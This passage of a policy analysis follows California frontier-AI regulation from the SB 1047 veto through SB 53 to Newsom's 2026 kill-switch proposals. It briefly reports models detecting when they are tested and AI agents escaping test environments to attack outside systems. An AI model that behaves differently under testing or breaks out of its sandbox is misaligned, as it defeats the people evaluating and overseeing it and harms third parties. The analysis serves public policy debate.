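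Chayes had run research laboratories at Microsoft before she moved to Berkeley. Microsoft was the main investor in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, but Chayes had left Microsoft more than four years before the veto. Her statement for the release was as balanced as Cuéllar's. She wanted a "robust innovation economy" and more academic research, along with protection from "bad actors and grave harms".

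She had been more specific at the May summit, where she said that AI should be open source and not proprietary. She argued that when many communities use a model, more people test it, which makes it safer as long as a human stays involved. This argument works well for ordinary faults, which users notice and report, but less well for the harms in SB 1047, because someone who finds that a model can help build a weapon may not want to report it. Wiener had also praised open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so her support for open source does not necessarily suggest sympathy with the bill's opponents.

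Cuéllar later went to work for Anthropic, one of the companies whose regulation he had studied. In January 2026, seven months after the group's final report, he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) mentioned his work on the California group when it announced the appointment, and said that trustees had no financial stake in the company. In August 2026 he left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations, according to Anthropic.

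Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, noted that the study Cuéllar had co-led informed SB 53, and that Anthropic had endorsed that law. Cuéllar helped shape the state's approach to frontier AI and now represents a company subject to it. This is a fair reason to read the study with some care, but it is not evidence that he was thinking about a job at Anthropic when he worked on it. His move also complicates the original suspicion that the group would serve the opponents of SB 1047, because Anthropic had thought that bill good on balance.

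### Suspicion and support

The Los Angeles Times suggested that Newsom had announced the experts' role on the day of the veto "perhaps anticipating criticism". Some of the criticism was about the experts themselves. Mowshowitz wrote that, since Newsom was relying on Li and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, it sounded as though Andreessen Horowitz "did get to Newsom in the end". He called this regulatory capture, meaning an industry's control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. He allowed that the people influencing Newsom might change their minds once they saw what use-based rules looked like in practice.

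Mowshowitz was guessing about why Li was chosen. Her investor and her opposition to the bill were both on record, but neither shows that the investor had any part in her selection, and the existing partnership with Stanford is a simpler explanation. The complaint about lack of balance is stronger. One co-lead had campaigned against SB 1047 and none had publicly supported it, although its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are at least as eminent as Li. Newsom could have added a supporter without giving up the partnership, since he had already gone outside it to choose Cuéllar.

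A critic writing in Tech Policy Press compared Newsom's call for a report to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which are notorious for demanding more research to delay regulation. The comparison was reasonable in September 2024, when the group had no deadline. It looks weaker now, because the final report came out less than nine months after the veto, early enough for the Legislature to use it that year.

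There was also a good case for the three. Between them they knew how AI systems are built, how courts apply laws and how governments handle security threats. They came from research institutions and planned to take public comments on a draft, so critics could object before it was final. Li's opposition to SB 1047 could even have been an advantage, because if she endorsed new rules, AI companies would find it hard to dismiss them as the work of alarmists.

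Wiener had the most reason to resent the choice, but he ended up using the group's work. In July 2025 he expanded SB 53 based on its recommendations, and his office called its leaders "some of the world's leading AI experts" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He had a political motive for the compliment, since Newsom would find it harder to veto a bill that his own experts supported. But Wiener would hardly have used the recommendations in his new bill if he had thought they were worthless.

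In December 2024, it was still unclear what the group would recommend. On December 18, a week after the co-leads published their plan, Bloomberg Law's *Newsom's California AI Safety Experts Eye Less Intrusive Policy* (2024) reported that, according to people involved in the project, the group might propose an approach less intrusive for developers than SB 1047. This was unsurprising, because Newsom had just rejected the stricter approach and the group was looking for something he might accept. But the co-leads had promised to start from the scientific evidence, and the first draft of their review was three months away.

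## How the governor's reasons fared in 2025 and 2026

The working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on March 18, 2025, and the final version on June 17. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing under the three co-leads. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it addressed two of Newsom's reasons for the veto, the lack of evidence behind SB 1047 and its use of size thresholds, and supported them only in part.

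### What counted as evidence

Newsom had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" without saying whether evidence would include test results or only past harm. The working group counted both, along with simulations and comparisons with earlier technologies. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

The group also worried about waiting too long. It took the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may adopt useless measures, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The group therefore favored rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure requirements and incident reports. SB 1047's test records and audits would have produced some evidence, so this reasoning is somewhat at odds with the veto.

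The group came closest to a trajectory analysis in a short account of what had changed since September 2024. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic said it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could lead testers to underestimate the danger. Singer said these findings did not indicate an immediate risk but showed how fast AI was progressing, according to Pasadena Now.

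Much of this evidence came from tests that companies ran on their own models and chose to publish. It supports Newsom's concession that the risks were real, but is weaker support for any particular rule. The working group itself called current testing methods "nascent and ad hoc".

### Compute thresholds as a first filter

The group gave more support to Newsom's objection to compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues found that the amount of training compute had only "limited predictive power" for risk, since a model's danger also depends on how people distribute and use it. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, and reasoning models do more of their computing during use. The group strengthened this criticism after the draft and concluded that training compute thresholds "should not be used alone".

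The California Report on Frontier AI Policy still suggested that compute thresholds might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities" that need closer attention. SB 1047 used its thresholds in much the same way, to decide which developers had to test their models.

The group also pointed out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. This counts against the veto message, because Newsom wanted to evaluate "actual risks" regardless of size. A law that requires a safety plan before training, as SB 1047 did, cannot use test results to decide who must write one.

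In principle, the group saw promise in thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's effects in the world. But experts had not agreed on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. The group also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a measure when it stopped working. SB 1047 let a state agency change the compute figures but not replace compute as a measure, so Newsom had a point about adaptability.

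The working group was less definite about Newsom's preference for use-based regulation. It acknowledged that a model's use in hiring, housing or health care could matter when setting thresholds, but it treated comments asking for use-based rules as outside its scope. It also gave no example of the small, specialized and dangerous model he had warned about. Its example of a small developer with an influential model was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are general-purpose.

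### The recommendations and their reception

According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the draft suggested that lawmakers consider requiring companies to disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models, and protecting whistleblowers. It also suggested that they assess whether a system was needed to inform the government of harmful models.

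The final version explained how independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting might work. Companies' terms of service often forbid outsiders to do safety research, so the group favored legal protection for independent evaluators. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can violate its own safety policy without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that lawmakers consider broader protection, and raised the question of covering contractors. It proposed that developers be required to report incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily, with a narrow definition of "incident" at first so that important cases would not get lost among trivial ones.

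SB 1047 included outside audits, broad whistleblower protection and incident reports. The working group's main principles left out the bill's more contentious parts, namely the kill switch, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The December 2024 prediction that the group would propose something less intrusive than the bill was correct.

Anthropic welcomed the draft, praised Newsom for starting the discussion, and thought the state could increase transparency in a "light-touch way". The group received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and nonprofits. Some objected to the draft's comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily. Others argued that disclosure needed a clearer connection to accountability. Some considered compute thresholds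 necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

In a press release, Wiener linked SB 53 to the group's work and said the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. His use of the report is the best evidence that SB 1047's supporters came to trust the group.

Most of the final report's advice concerned the companies that develop models, which does not support Mowshowitz's fear that the choice of Li meant Newsom would regulate uses instead of models. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the outside experts who reviewed the draft. His involvement partly answers the complaint that the group lacked balance, though reviewing a draft does not imply endorsing it.

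### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after the veto. The new law kept SB 1047's compute threshold but replaced many of its duties with disclosure requirements.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, and of some fine-tuned models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
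| Safety protocol | Developer writes one before training, follows it and publishes a redacted copy | Large developer publishes a safety framework and follows it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
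| Liability | Developer must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No general duty of care; large developer answers for breaking disclosure rules or its own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the Legislature dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised its revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns.

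SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. A large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its published framework, even if the failure neither causes nor threatens harm. However, for a model with $200 million of training compute, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation was 20 times as high as SB 53's.

SB 53 also dropped the $100 million cost test, one of SB 1047's weaker features. At $0.75 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $75 million, so a new model would have needed about 1.33 × 10^26 operations to meet that test. At $0.40, it would have needed 2.5 × 10^26. SB 53's threshold does not rise when computing gets cheaper.

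Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which does not cover small models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous they are. SB 53's revenue threshold arguably makes the problem worse. Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue spends $150 million training a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have placed all its duties on that company. SB 53 requires the company to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents, but not to write and follow a safety framework. The working group had cautioned against general thresholds based on a company's characteristics because a small company can build a risky model.

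His warning about a "false sense of security" applies to SB 53 for the same reason. The law also applies whether or not people use a model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. If these objections were decisive in 2024, they should have counted against SB 53 too.

SB 53 does better on evidence because its published frameworks and incident reports give lawmakers information they would otherwise have to request from companies. It also requires large developers to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But its thresholds are less adaptable than SB 1047's, because a state department recommends new definitions every year but only the Legislature can adopt them.

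SB 53 differs most from SB 1047 on audits, the kill switch and legal liability, none of which Newsom's veto message specifically criticized. Li had objected to the kill switch and the California Chamber of Commerce to liability, and SB 53 satisfied both of them. This strengthens the suspicion that the burden on industry mattered more to Newsom than SB 1047's neglect of small models. However, he had also complained of "stringent standards", and SB 53's lighter duties do answer that complaint.

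### The forecasts of autumn 2024

After the veto, some commentators warned SB 1047's opponents that they might get something worse. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, thought Newsom wanted a bill covering AI models of all sizes and predicted that the next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", referring to the actors' union. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, expected use-based rules like those in the European Union's AI Act, with a growing list of things that developers and users must prevent. Ball also worried about use-based rules and accepted that worse bills were possible, but thought people could avoid them by being "smarter, friendlier, and less cynical".

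Hammond and Mowshowitz were wrong about frontier model regulation in 2025. SB 53 imposed narrower duties than SB 1047 but still regulated models by size. It was much closer to what Ball wanted, which was to begin with transparency.

California did pass more rules for particular uses. In September 2026 Newsom signed dozens of AI-related bills, including some to protect children and workers, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). But these laws supplemented a frontier law, and the veto probably did not cause them. Newsom had already signed 17 AI bills in the session when he vetoed SB 1047, and AB 1018, a later bill on algorithmic discrimination, stalled in 2025.

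Some people still wanted a much broader law on frontier AI. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

A commenter called Teortaxes predicted that SB 1047 would come back stronger than the people asking for a veto wanted. Mowshowitz replied that it would come back "wrong" instead. He also listed developments that might change the governor's mind, including particular AI incidents and a change in Newsom's political incentives. Both forecasts looked more plausible in 2026.

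### The return of the kill switch

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules for AI. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies and websites. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders had also endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

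The order gave the Government Operations Agency and the state's emergency services office until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. Newsom asked them how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, and a kill switch. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

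Newsom also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". SB 53's existing provision on loss of control applies only when the incident causes death or bodily injury, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone.

Newsom chose four new advisers, whom his office named five days later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

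- Jason Goldman, who had led product work at Google and Twitter before becoming the White House's first chief digital officer.
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House science office.
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

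None of the 2025 co-leads was on the panel. Cuéllar had joined Anthropic the month before and would have had a conflict of interest. Hadfield had reviewed the working group's draft, which gave the panel some continuity with the earlier work. The new panel had more background in governance than in building AI, which suited its assignment to propose changes in the law.

### Stronger proposals than SB 1047

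The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. It proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). SB 1047 would have let each developer largely choose its own tests and safeguards.

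Like SB 1047, the shutdown proposal would require developers to be able to stop their own models, but it would also let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reported that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. A state order would do little about copies that other people had already downloaded.

The agencies recommended licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them to companies. Assigning them would address a weakness in SB 1047, which would have had developers hire their own auditors. Rif Saurous, who works for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. Newsom had recently signed two bills that prepared for such a system, one on organizations that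 verify AI safety and another creating a registry of AI auditors.

Other proposals would give companies 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours and would have protected contractors.

A more novel idea was to let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The agencies wanted the cap as a standby power and wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." That quotation comes from AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a campaign that wants a cap now because the danger may become clear too late. As in the dispute over SB 1047, the state has to decide how much evidence it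 needs before acting.

Some of Newsom's reasons for the veto fit these proposals better than others. Baseline standards for all AI companies would finally address his complaint about small models, if lawmakers do not add a size exemption. They would also bring Hammond's forecast closer to coming true. But the proposals focus far more on how models are developed and controlled than on particular uses. Newsom's demand for evidence has held up best, because in 2024 nobody could cite a case of AI agents escaping from tests and attacking outside companies.

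That makes his change of position defensible, but it does not prove that the evidence caused it. The incidents also alarmed the public, and Newsom presented the recommendations in Washington while many people expected him to run for president. The new evidence and the political incentives appeared at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Cuéllar, responding for Anthropic, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

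Newsom had suggested a special legislative session in September but had not called one by December 1. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he said on November 23, as quoted in Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly committed to one. On December 1 he announced that he would instead issue another executive order the following week, so that agencies could begin preparing for laws he expected to pass within months. Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). With a new Legislature due to take office on December 7, any decision to call a special session was more likely to be Becerra's.
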